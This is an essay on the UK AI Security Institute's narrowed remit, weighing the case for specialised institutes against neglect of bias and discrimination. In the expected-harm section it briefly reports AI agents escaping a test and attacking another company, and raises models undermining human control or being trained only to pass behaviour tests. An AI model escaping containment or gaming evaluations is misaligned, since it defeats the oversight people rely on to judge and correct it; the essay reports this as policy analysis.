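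An experiment could test whether narrow remits reduce trust, and researchers have run similar experiments with news headlines about AI catastrophe. Pollsters would tell a random half of their sample that AISI tests whether models help with weapons and hacking. They would tell the other half that it tests for those dangers and for discrimination, then ask everyone how much they trusted it. If the second group's trust was no higher, the critics would have to base their argument on fairness and participation instead.

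### Ministers, experts and citizens' panels

Defenders of AISI answer the complaint about participation by pointing out that elected ministers set its remit and have to justify it to Parliament. Sunak defended the original focus publicly, and Computer Weekly quoted him as saying that extreme risks were nothing to lose sleep over yet but that the consequences would be "incredibly serious". Voters removed his government the following year, and its successor kept AISI. Narayan's session with the human rights committee is an ordinary example of this accountability. At that session, Baroness Chakrabarti asked which regulators could block a dangerous AI system before release, and pointed out that Britain has no general system of prior approval like the one for medicines.

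This is a good reply to the claim that AISI has no democratic basis, but a weaker defence of its choice of risks. Parliament set the Bank of England's objectives in an Act, and the chancellor restates the inflation target in a letter every year, whereas AISI has no statute and ministers changed its remit with a speech and a press release. Elections are also a poor way to correct a remit. If only a few per cent of voters rank AI among their main concerns, hardly any will choose a government because of what AISI tests.

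Another common reply is that technical testing is a matter for experts, which is true, but their expertise does not extend to choosing which dangers to prioritise. The Bank sets interest rates without consulting the public, and there is likewise no need to ask the public to design a practice network for testing a model's hacking skills. Evaluators can measure how often a model breaks into a network, or how much its score for a CV changes with the applicant's name, but neither measurement is enough to decide which problem should get the next £1 million. *Bletchley declaration*, an academic commentary in The Conversation, similarly argues that turning the summit's principles into regulation must not be left to "technocratic elites".

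Critics most often propose citizens' panels as the remedy for such decisions. Organisers choose members of the public to reflect the wider population, pay them for their time, let them question specialists who disagree with one another, and ask them to agree on recommendations. Connected by Data ran the People's Panel on AI alongside the AI Fringe. About a dozen people followed the events, considered what the summit had decided, and called for a system of governance that "places citizens at the heart of decision making". The Ada Lovelace Institute also recommends that policymakers hold workshops on their proposals with varied groups.

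Panels have weaknesses that their supporters should admit. Whoever picks the specialists has considerable influence over the result, and a panel could not see AISI's secret findings on weapons. A dozen people can't include everyone whom AI puts at particular risk. Even the Ada Lovelace and Turing researchers, with a larger budget, found only 353 Black people on the whole panel from which they drew their sample. Organisers would have to invite some people because of experiences such as being wrongly accused of benefit fraud, and accept that the group would no longer be a cross-section of the country.

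For AISI, a panel could meet about every two years to discuss in broad terms which dangers the institute should cover, leaving the tests to the staff. Ministers would still make the final decision but would have to publish their reasons for rejecting any recommendation. Polls show that people fear fraud, security threats and extinction, so the panel would be unlikely to tell AISI to drop its present work. It might well have asked Kyle, before his Munich speech, why bias was being removed from AISI's remit.

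## The case for specialised institutes

Ten days after the Munich speech, Peter Kyle gave Parliament some reasons for the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that AISI should gather scientific evidence on the most serious risks to help policymakers keep the country safe. He said the AI capabilities that matter most to national security had clearly increased over the previous 18 months. He also wrote that the change matched what the public expected of such a body, but cited no poll.

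Kyle (2025) told MPs in a written statement from the same day, *AI Security Institute*, that the new name better reflected the priorities AISI's team had "always focussed on". UKAuthority reported that Ian Hogarth had made the same claim at the renaming. The 2023 founding paper casts doubt on that claim, but a narrow remit could be wise even if ministers are wrong about when it became narrow.

Neither man argued for specialising at much length. There are five separate arguments for it, and they don't all support the same remit.

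### Scarce experts

Few people can build a realistic test of whether a model can break into a protected network or talk a beginner through growing a dangerous virus, and AISI has to recruit them on government pay. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call AISI's technical staff "its most critical asset", warn against overstretching them, and want AISI to work where it adds something nobody else can, rather than become a research funder or lead the public sector's adoption of AI.

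Extra subjects would also compete for resources that more hiring can't easily supply. If a developer gave AISI ten working days with a model before release, a separate team could test for bias in that time, but it would share the same query allowance and rely on the same engineers to keep the testing software running. A company that receives three urgent findings before launch will probably deal with all of them, but one that receives thirty will choose among them, and may choose the cheapest to fix.

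This is a good argument against making AISI responsible for the welfare software of every council in Britain, but it is much weaker against a small team that measures bias in the models AISI already tests. Such a team would need statisticians, social scientists and people who know discrimination law, and hiring them would not take anyone off the cyber team. If it cost £1 million a year, it would use about 1.5% of AISI's budget.

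Money is also less tight than it was. The latest Budget committed another £500 million to a package that includes frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

Ministers have treated AISI as able to take on more. Andy Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries and to companies that want independent evaluations, on top of its new work on incidents and international standards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI also help Britain's AI assurance firms to grow, partly by setting requirements for the firms that check AI in critical infrastructure, and they accept that this would take a political decision to widen its mandate. So even people who worry about diluting AISI's work think some additions are worthwhile, and they would have to explain why testing frontier models for bias isn't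 one of them.

### Secret intelligence

A private laboratory can test a model's general knowledge of biology, but it doesn't know everything that weapons scientists and intelligence agencies know about how attacks fail. A state institute can put this knowledge to use roughly as follows:

1. Government specialists identify the steps that usually defeat people who try to build a weapon, which are secret because a list of them would help the next attempt.
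2. Evaluators with security clearance write tasks about those steps.
3. They give the tasks to a model, preferably before its release.
4. They tell the developer which safeguards need work, without revealing the secret material behind the test.

A university could do the third step if a developer let it, but not the first two. In his letter, Kyle listed the partners that make those two steps possible. AISI works with the defence ministry's science laboratory on models' dual-use scientific abilities, with the National Cyber Security Centre on hacking, and with the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the wider "national security community". In the United States, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, told the White House in 2025 that the government should build the capacity to evaluate both American and rival countries' models for national security.

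This seems to be the best of the five arguments for having a state institute, but it doesn't show that the institute should leave anything out. The state also has privileged information about everyday harm. In the invented benefits office, a tester needed old claims whose outcomes the office already knew, which no outside researcher could have got without the office's help. Tax, police and immigration records are similar. If the government should test models for weapons risks because only it has the necessary knowledge, it should also test the tools it uses on its citizens, though a different body could do that.

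Specialised testing also doesn't have to happen in one state body. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), signed by more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations, calls on every frontier company to let outside evaluators work inside it. Each company would host several evaluation organisations, each expert in a different area of risk. The evaluators would keep full editorial control and take no payment that depended on their findings. They would also be open about their methods and results, which a team working from secret intelligence often can't be. A company could have both kinds of evaluator, with AISI doing the classified work.

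Britain faces a further difficulty because the intelligence is British and the leading models are mostly American. When the White House asked developers to hold back new models in September 2026, AISI could not use its cleared staff and secret test material on them. This problem doesn't arise with open-weight models, and Kyle's letter instructed AISI to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed".

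### A clear task

An institute with one job is easier to judge. MPs can ask whether AISI spotted a dangerous ability before criminals did, and whether developers repaired the safeguards it broke. A body meant to make AI good for society would be much harder to judge, because almost any year's work would count as progress.

*The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) makes this point formally, using a model of officials who work hard partly to build a reputation. When an agency pursues many goals, or its goals are unclear, outsiders learn less from its results about how able its officials are. The officials then have less to gain from effort, so they work less hard.

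Other evaluators can check some of AISI's findings. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months. Over a year, tasks become nearly three times as long if they double every eight months and more than five times as long if they double every five. Evaluators can test the next models to see which figure was closer to the truth.

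But outsiders can only hold AISI to a clear task if they can see how well it does it, and it publishes only part of its work. Ministers can also change the task without a vote, and they describe it loosely, as Kyle's two documents of 24 February 2025 show. In the letter he wrote that AISI "will not focus on" bias, which sounds like a decision, but in the statement he wrote that its work "doesn't centre on" the subject, which sounds like a description of existing practice. An MP couldn't have told from these two sentences whether AISI had stopped doing something.

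There is also no agreed standard for AISI to measure danger against. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in how Britain deals with AI, beginning with the need to define harms and acceptable risks. Another is the lack of legal powers to get access to models. AISI can report that a model succeeds at a hacking task 30% of the time, but if nobody has decided whether 30% is too much, MPs can't easily tell whether AISI or the developer should have done more.

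The economics of incentives also gives a reason to keep bias out of AISI, even if bias is no less important than the institute's other subjects. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that people responsible for several tasks tend to neglect those whose results are hard to measure. It is easier to tell whether a break-in to a practice network succeeded than whether a hiring tool is fair. If one institute covered both subjects, the staff working on bias might well see promotions and headlines go to those working on security. A separate body responsible only for bias would probably do better. This is a good reason to divide the work, provided the government gives bias to another body.

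### Large harms with small chances

The AISI directors' November letter about AI outpacing human control, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), is the best recent example of why governments pay attention to dangers that haven't happened yet. Both passages that Burnham read to MPs were warnings, with no requests to him and no estimate of the danger's probability.

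The demands that followed were Burnham's. According to the transcript published by Byrne, he set out four principles for discussion before Britain's G20 presidency:

- People must be able to control AI, tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers must be open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts must be able to check whether developers are managing the risks, perhaps by working inside their laboratories.
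- AI must serve good ends, with powerful models kept away from people who would misuse them.

The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, explains the concern that better AI can do more AI research, which in turn produces better AI. If this loop sped up, models that help with cyber-attacks or biological weapons could arrive before anyone had measured their abilities or tested safeguards against them. People still set the research priorities, though, and AISI accepts that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

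Invented numbers can illustrate the argument from large harms. If an AI-assisted catastrophe would kill a million people and has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, far more than most government programmes could hope to prevent. If the chance is 0.001%, the expected toll is ten. Few people would have a strong feeling about which of these tiny probabilities was right, but the first makes the danger a hundred times as important as the second.

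We also need to know how much an institute can reduce the danger. Suppose preventing one death is worth £2 million, roughly the value British officials use in road safety. To justify its £66 million a year by reducing this danger alone, AISI would have to prevent 33 expected deaths each year.

| Yearly chance of a million deaths | Expected deaths a year | Cut in risk needed to justify £66 million |
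|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 3.3% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 33% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 330%, which is impossible |

AISI is a bargain in the top row even if it does very little, but in the bottom row it would be a poor use of money even if it removed the danger completely. The calculation understates AISI's value in some ways, because the budget also pays for work on fraud and child sexual abuse, and because it leaves out the enormous harm that a disaster on this scale would do to survivors.

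Nobody can measure the probability in the first column. Most official estimates of rare disasters, such as floods, rely on a record of similar events, and there is no such record here. Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the problem is worse for loss of control, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Developers publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

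On this point, defenders can fairly reply that not knowing the probability is no reason to assume it is low. Someone who thinks the 0.1% and 0.001% figures equally likely should expect about 505 deaths a year, because the higher figure accounts for most of the average. But the same reasoning would justify public spending on any disaster that was big enough and could not be ruled out. The estimate should therefore depend on evidence, and there is now some. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked another company. Burnham told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, suffered a major attack that the government suspects AI tools made possible. None of this comes near a million deaths, but it makes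 the lowest figures for cyber-attacks harder to defend than they would have been in 2023.

How much an institute can cut the risk is almost as uncertain. Even if a company repairs every weak safeguard AISI finds, the repairs protect only that model, and open-weight models with similar hacking skills are released within months. So the repairs may mostly delay attacks. A delay of a few months would be very useful if banks and hospitals used it to fix their software, but of little use otherwise.

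Cotra's point can also support the defenders, because an institute that improved the methods would be useful even if it prevented nothing itself. If AISI could show that the true figure was close to 0.001%, ministers could justifiably spend the money elsewhere.

The expected-harm argument is not enough to decide what AISI should leave out, because it compares whole problems, while ministers decide on additional spending. Even if catastrophic risk deserves most of AISI's £66 million, the next £1 million could do more good on bias, since AISI has presumably already done the most useful work on catastrophic risk it could think of.

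### Subjects that attract political attack

In the written statement, Kyle described the work that AISI avoids as "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". The argument has merit because people who agree that discrimination is wrong can still disagree about how to measure it, while nearly everyone agrees that a model shouldn't help make nerve gas.

Suppose a fraud detector catches 80% of the guilty and wrongly flags 3% of the honest in each of two groups, but 10% of claims in one group are fraudulent and only 1% in the other. Honest people are equally likely to be flagged in either group, yet about 75% of the people flagged in the first group are guilty, against 21% in the second. An official who trusts every flag equally will therefore be wrong far more often about people flagged in the second group. Several computer scientists proved around 2016 that when the true rates differ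 between groups, no imperfect tool can wrongly flag the honest at the same rate, catch the guilty at the same rate, and make its flags equally reliable for both groups. Any institute that publishes a single fairness score has therefore chosen one kind of fairness over another, and politicians who prefer the other will notice.

Kyle also left out freedom of speech, which in Britain tends to worry the right more than the left. On a sympathetic reading, he was keeping AISI out of disputes between left and right so that both sides would accept its warnings about weapons. This has worked fairly well so far. Burnham, a Labour prime minister, told MPs in November that the Conservative Rishi Sunak deserved credit for founding AISI, and called the institute "a global asset".

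The pressure from abroad was greater. MacKenzie, in *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*, connects the renaming to a summit in Paris at which the US vice-president, JD Vance, criticised AI safety efforts. MacKenzie's organisation, Americans for Responsible Innovation, campaigns for AI safeguards. Its president, Brad Carson, said, "The title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on," and added that safety and security "go hand in hand". This is the tactical version of the argument, in which an institute gives up the word "safety" but continues the work. AISI did keep its work on loss of control, but ministers dropped bias as a subject.

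The American experience is a better test, since the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the US AI Safety Institute, had worked on fairness for years. In December 2019, while Donald Trump was president, NIST published a study of 189 facial recognition algorithms, many of which falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. It kept studying the subject, and in 2023 it listed the management of harmful bias among the features of trustworthy AI in its voluntary guidance for companies.

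Trump returned to office in January 2025 and ordered a policy of developing AI free from "ideological bias". Wired reported that in March NIST sent its consortium a new agreement that no longer encouraged members to help find and fix models that discriminate by gender, race, age or wealth. NIST instead asked them to prioritise reducing ideological bias, and left out work on labelling AI-generated content. In July the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk.

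Defenders of narrow remits can fairly say they warned about this. Work on fairness made a respected technical agency a target, and the American institute, renamed CAISI, has survived with a list of dangers that few people dispute.

But the US AI Safety Institute had already concentrated on security before the attack. In November 2024 it set up a taskforce with the defence, energy and homeland security departments to test models for national-security risks. The institute still lost its name, and "AI safety" disappeared from the agreement together with "AI fairness". When Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the new name in June 2025, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". If a minister can attack even work on national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, an institute's choice of subjects won't protect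 it for long. Loss of control may be the next subject to be attacked, since people who want to slow AI down and people who don't are now arguing about it in public.

The US government stayed involved in arguments about bias after it dropped fairness. Under the Action Plan, CAISI was to check whether Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's positions. In September 2025, CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading party narratives about four times as often as the American models it compared them with. This finding was probably useful, but it came from a specialised security institute testing for bias, and evaluators had to decide which statements were misleading. The government had changed which biases it treated as important, and the engineers who had spent years measuring fairness-related bias had less say.

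Leaving a subject out of an institute's remit seems to protect the institute a little, but it also concedes that the subject is political rather than technical. That concession is damaging because part of the work is technical. NIST, for example, was able to count false matches without a theory of justice.

Britain can also protect bodies that do contested work by giving them independence in law. The Office for Budget Responsibility regularly publishes forecasts that embarrass the chancellor, and it can because an Act of Parliament sets out its duties and guarantees its discretion. AISI has no such law. If ministers worry about political attacks, a statute would protect AISI's work on weapons as well as any work on bias.

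### Who takes the harms left out

The arguments from secret intelligence and from large harms support AISI's present work even if no other public body ever looks at bias. If the danger is real and only AISI can test for it, AISI should do so.

The other three arguments, including the one from scarce experts, depend to some degree on what other bodies do. A burns surgeon should refuse to set broken legs in a city hospital with an orthopaedic ward, but not on a remote island with no other doctor. Likewise, the less other bodies do about biased models, the more AISI should be willing to divert its experts to help.

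The accountability argument needs another named body, because otherwise the government makes clear who is responsible for cyber-attacks only by leaving it unclear who is responsible for discrimination. Kyle's letter named only a grant scheme and a programme of work. MPs can ask the minister whether hiring tools are getting fairer, but neither the scheme nor the programme has a chair like Hogarth whose only job is to know. Parliament doesn't need a single institute for everything. The committee report *Guardrails for growth* covered safety and digital rights in separate chapters.

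The argument about political attack, more than the others, depends on another body taking on the work on discrimination, and that body would have to withstand political pressure better than AISI. If discrimination is too politically risky a subject for an institute that the prime minister praises in public, it will be at least as risky for a small team with less money and fewer allies. In the United States, NIST was the obvious home for this work, as an old and widely trusted agency with decades of experience in measurement, but politicians attacked its fairness work too.

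## Whether attention to catastrophic risk crowds out present harms

Some critics of AISI go further and argue that governments neglect documented harms *because* they are preoccupied with catastrophe. If this distraction hypothesis is true, it undermines the compromise that defenders of specialised institutes usually offer, in which AISI works on catastrophe and another body works on bias, because the other body would always struggle for money and attention.

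In a June 2023 editorial, *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debates risk, quotes the editorial and replies to it.

"Attention" can mean several things here:

- **Public attention.** Stories about catastrophe may make ordinary people worry less about biased or intrusive AI.
- **Money and staff.** Institutes such as AISI may absorb funds and experts that would otherwise have gone to work on documented harms.
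- **Research.** Evaluators may stop studying documented harms because governments and developers are more interested in catastrophe.

Any of these could happen without the others, and each is a claim about causes, which makes it harder to prove. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out one version of the argument, in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, distracting from the harm AI does now. A simpler explanation for the boom is that ChatGPT brought in the investment, which then made people more worried about extinction. AISI's founding, the public's alarm and the retreat from fairness work all came after ChatGPT's launch, so showing that one followed another doesn't prove that one caused the other.

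### What frightening headlines do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of catastrophic risk draws public attention away from present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people and preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance so that they couldn't change them to fit the results. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice.

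The experiments had four groups. Three of them read five headlines, each with its opening lines, about either AI as a threat to humanity, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. The control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The headlines about extinction raised concern slightly. Compared with the control group, their readers rated AI's capability to cause a catastrophe 0.28 points higher on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 points higher in June.

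If the headlines had also distracted people, the same readers should have given present harms lower ratings than the control group did. This is how their ratings of present harms differed:

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference from control group | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
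| AI's capability to cause present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upwards because they had preregistered 69 hypotheses. With that many tests, three or four would probably fall below 0.05 even if the headlines had no effect.

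Six of the seven differences are increases, and only the February one is clearly more than chance. The other difference, a fall of 0.42 points in May, is the result the distraction hypothesis predicts, and it only just missed the threshold. The fall did not reappear in the larger June experiment, but everyone in that experiment was American. Only the May experiment included British participants, so the evidence about British readers is weaker than the total of 10,800 suggests.

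All four groups rated present harms as more likely than existential ones and thought AI more capable of causing them. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a blog post sympathetic to worries about extinction, goes further and treats the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

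The experiments provide limited evidence because they measured what individuals thought after reading five headlines. A person can worry about two dangers at once, but a minister with time for one AI bill in a session of Parliament, or with £1 million left to spend, has to choose between them. Ministers also respond to lobbying, allies such as the United States and briefings from their officials, and the experiments tested none of these influences.

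Everyone in the experiments had also lived through at least a year of news about AI and extinction. If that news had already reduced concern about present harms in all four groups, comparing the groups could not reveal it. Such a reduction seems unlikely given how highly every group rated present harms, and British polls show plenty of worry about both present harms and extinction.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on why people treat AI as human, takes the view that experiments weigh against the idea that catastrophic risk distracts individuals from present harms. The experiments don't show how a focus on catastrophic risk affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

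A test of whether catastrophic risk has drawn political attention away from present harms would have to count something limited, such as ministerial speeches, parliamentary questions and committee hearings. Researchers could compare how many dealt with AI and discrimination, and how many with extreme risks, before and after the Bletchley summit. MPs and peers have continued to hold hearings on discrimination, as the human rights committee's inquiry shows, but without a count we can't tell whether they would have held more if ministers had never become interested in catastrophic risk.

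### Budgets

AISI has £66 million a year, while the Fairness Innovation Challenge, the grant scheme that Peter Kyle cited when he took bias out of AISI's remit, had £400,000. AISI's predecessor, the Foundation Model Taskforce, began in 2023 with £100 million. In February 2024, the government gave Britain's regulators a total of £10 million to build AI expertise.

AISI is harder to compare with any single regulator, because a regulator's budget covers much more than AI. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law, had about £17.1 million a year for all its work when AISI opened, roughly a quarter of what AISI has now. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, had about 1,000 staff, many more than AISI, but most did not work on AI.

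These figures support the critics' complaint about priorities, but not yet their claim that a focus on catastrophic risk distracts from present harms. If a city spends £66 million on a bridge and £400,000 on libraries, its councillors may have poor priorities, but the libraries might have received £400,000 even without the bridge.

The available evidence suggests that AISI did not take money from the two regulators. The equality commission's budget had stayed at about £17.1 million since 2016, so inflation had been reducing its real value for seven years before AISI existed. The data protection regulator gets most of its income from fees that organisations pay for handling personal data, which were never available for testing frontier models.

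Displacement is more plausible inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which ran both AISI and the main government programmes on AI fairness until July 2026. The department included the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which had published a long review of bias in algorithms in 2020. When the UK government founded AISI, it said that the institute's evaluations of societal impacts would build on the centre's work. But it had disbanded the centre's independent advisory board in September 2023, the same month the new taskforce announced its own. The timing fits the distraction hypothesis, but the government may have had other reasons to disband the board, and this doesn't show whether spending on fairness fell.

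To test for displacement, researchers would need to estimate what the government would have spent on documented harms if AISI had never existed. One method is to compare countries. Suppose a country spends £10 million a year on AI fairness, sets up an institute like AISI, and three years later spends £12 million a year. If a similar country with no institute went from £10 million to £17 million over the same period, the institute may have reduced annual spending on fairness by about £5 million, even though that spending rose. If the second country reached only £11 million, the institute may have helped. The method is weak because countries that set up institutes differ from those that don't, and there are few of either to compare.

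A document showing that a minister or official moved money or posts from fairness work to AISI would be simpler evidence of crowding out, but the critics discussed here haven't produced one.

Concern about advanced AI can also bring funding to related subjects. In 2024, the UK government earmarked £8.5 million for AISI's Systemic Safety Grants, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. The grants pay outside researchers to study how AI affects the systems that society depends on, and the first call for applications included social bias. The scheme was about 21 times as large as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, and it probably would not have existed without AISI.

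The grants were also small compared with the AI Security Institute's spending on other subjects. The institute reports that by February 2026 the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend, had £27 million for its first 60 projects, though some of this came from partner organisations.

### What AISI studied before the renaming

AISI did once study discrimination. The AI Safety Institute (2024) described two experiments it had shown at Bletchley. In one, researchers wrote profiles of teenagers with various interests, hobbies and personalities, and asked a language model to act as the teenager's friend and recommend a career. They then changed only the teenager's sex or the parents' jobs.

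When the researchers told the model that a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, it recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. When they said the parents were less affluent, it recommended diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74%. The researchers chose career advice because it could plausibly change a real person's future earnings.

In the other experiment, AISI repeated an earlier academic study of image generators on a wider range of models, including newer ones. The newer models made better pictures but still relied on stereotypes. For example, when asked for "a poor white person", some models still produced mostly non-white faces.

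AISI described these as demonstrations, not robust evaluations. But they show that AISI could do the modest bias testing that critics can most reasonably ask of it, since the career experiment is close to giving a model identical CVs under different names.

In the same document, AISI said that its next studies of societal impact would focus on "psychological and epistemic impacts", meaning effects on people's minds and beliefs. So it was already turning away from discrimination in February 2024, a year before Kyle announced that bias was outside its remit. Perhaps Kyle was partly right that AISI's work "won't change".

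### What it has studied since

The AI Security Institute lists 97 blog posts from February 2024 to late October 2026, 25 from before its renaming and 72 from after. Judging by titles and summaries, and leaving out work on crime, about one in eight posts in each period deals mainly with AI's effects on people or society. The count is rough, since the institute doesn't publish everything and some posts may announce partnerships instead of findings. But it doesn't suggest that work on weapons and hacking pushed out societal research in general.

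AISI's largest published study of this kind is about persuasion. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants, run by researchers from AISI and several universities. Participants rated their agreement with a political position, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and rated their agreement again. The researchers covered 707 positions and compared the changes with those in a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

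The main result of the AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* was that personalising arguments changed opinions by less than one percentage point. This goes against the common fear that AI will be dangerous because it can tailor its arguments to each voter. Training a model on examples of successful persuasion made much more difference, and could make a small open model as persuasive as much larger ones. Telling models to use a lot of facts and evidence also had a larger effect, making them 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to persuade.

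The researchers also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made, and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. They could not tell whether people would sit through such long conversations outside an experiment.

AISI also examined whether chatbots misinform voters. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) estimates that 13% of eligible British voters used conversational AI to look up political information in the week before the 2024 general election. In trials with 2,858 people, those who asked a chatbot about political issues learned as much as those who searched the internet themselves, and came away believing less misinformation. AISI could therefore report that a harm many people feared was smaller than expected, which is useful for ministers to know.

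Emotional reliance on AI is further from national security. In a survey of 2,028 people in Britain, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4% did so every day. Researchers also followed an online forum for users of Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. Users normally wrote about 33 posts an hour, but during one outage they wrote more than 30 times as many, and many of those posts described anxiety, lost sleep or other symptoms of withdrawal. People who post on such a forum are probably more attached to their chatbots than most users, so these posts can't show how common the problem is.

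AISI has also worked on AI-generated child sexual abuse images, which are among the clearest documented harms. One report found 3,512 of them on a single dark-web forum in a month. British law makes it a crime to create such images, so even developers could not test whether their own models would produce them. The AI Security Institute's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* explains that AISI helped shape a law that lets authorised organisations run these tests under strict conditions. In December 2025, AISI published a safety protocol, written with the child-protection organisation Thorn, for developers and the websites that host models.

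In 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) began a programme on societal resilience, which tracks how businesses and individuals use AI and looks for large problems, such as people relying on it too much. According to AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, this work concentrates on sectors where people meet AI in ways they can't necessarily "control or consent to". That description fits people claiming benefits. AISI also awarded its first 20 Systemic Safety Grants in April 2025, each worth up to £200,000, according to its *Strengthening AI resilience*.

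### The missing subject

Discrimination has nearly disappeared from this record. None of the 97 blog titles mentions bias or discrimination, and the resilience programme's list of large-scale risks includes unstable markets, job losses and threats to infrastructure, but not unfair treatment. In 2023, AISI asked whether the career advice AI gave depended on how rich a teenager's parents were. In 2025, it planned instead to study whether AI advice on health, relationships or careers improves or damages people's wellbeing.

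In its trends report, AISI says it studies societal effects "closely coupled with capability progress" and leaves out more diffuse economic and environmental ones. Persuasion fits this rule well, because larger models are more persuasive. Bias fits less well, since AISI found that image generators improved without losing their stereotypes. Dependence on companion apps does not fit well either, because those apps can run on ordinary models. AISI measured the difference in career advice directly in the model's answers, so it was not a diffuse effect on society.

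The better explanation is that AISI's researchers had moved on to other questions by early 2024, and that Kyle's exclusion of bias a year later discouraged them from going back. If so, work on persuasion and emotional reliance displaced work on discrimination at least as much as work on weapons did. The best way to check would be to compare how many staff AISI assigns to each subject, but it has not published those figures.

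### Who else tests for social harm

It would matter less that AISI stopped testing for discrimination if others were doing so. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, looked at who tests general-purpose models for seven kinds of social impact:

- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content, such as hate speech
- worse performance for some groups than for others
- environmental costs
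- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content

Researchers collected 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model, and 248 sources published after release, most of them by outsiders such as academics. They scored each source on each subject from 0, for no evaluation, to 3, for one detailed enough to understand properly. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and outsiders' evaluations 2.64.

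That comparison exaggerates the gap between developers and outside evaluators. Reuel and colleagues found outside evaluations by searching for work on these seven subjects, so nearly every one had something to report, but they included developers' reports whether or not these dealt with social impacts. They also scored how fully a source described its tests, not whether the tests were any good. Still, outsiders clearly do most of the detailed public work on bias, and developers publish little. Only 8% of developers' reports covered the working conditions of data labellers and moderators, and outsiders can't easily fill that gap without information from the companies.

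The change over time is more relevant to the distraction hypothesis. Meta published detailed bias results with several of its early models but only vague statements with the latest one that Reuel and colleagues examined, and they saw similar declines at Google and Anthropic. Developers' average score for bias was 1.5 in the first quarter of 2023 and 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025. It rose to 1.09 in the following quarter, but each quarter covers only a few models and the figures vary widely.

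Bias reporting declined in the years when governments and developers were building up their tests for catastrophic risk, as the distraction hypothesis predicts. But Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models, who gave other reasons. One said that bias was not a priority in the current political climate and was "something we downplay". The same person said that companies often run such tests only when they help sell a product, affect the business directly or are required by regulation. Several said that good tests for these harms don't exist, and one at a non-profit mentioned a shortage of researchers. In the remarks included in the study, no interviewee blamed work on catastrophic risk.

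Interviewees said that companies test intensively for offensive content because it embarrasses them. This suggests that developers choose which present harms to test for based on what could damage their business. An unfair career recommendation to a teenager is unlikely to embarrass anybody, because the teenager would never recognise it as unfair.

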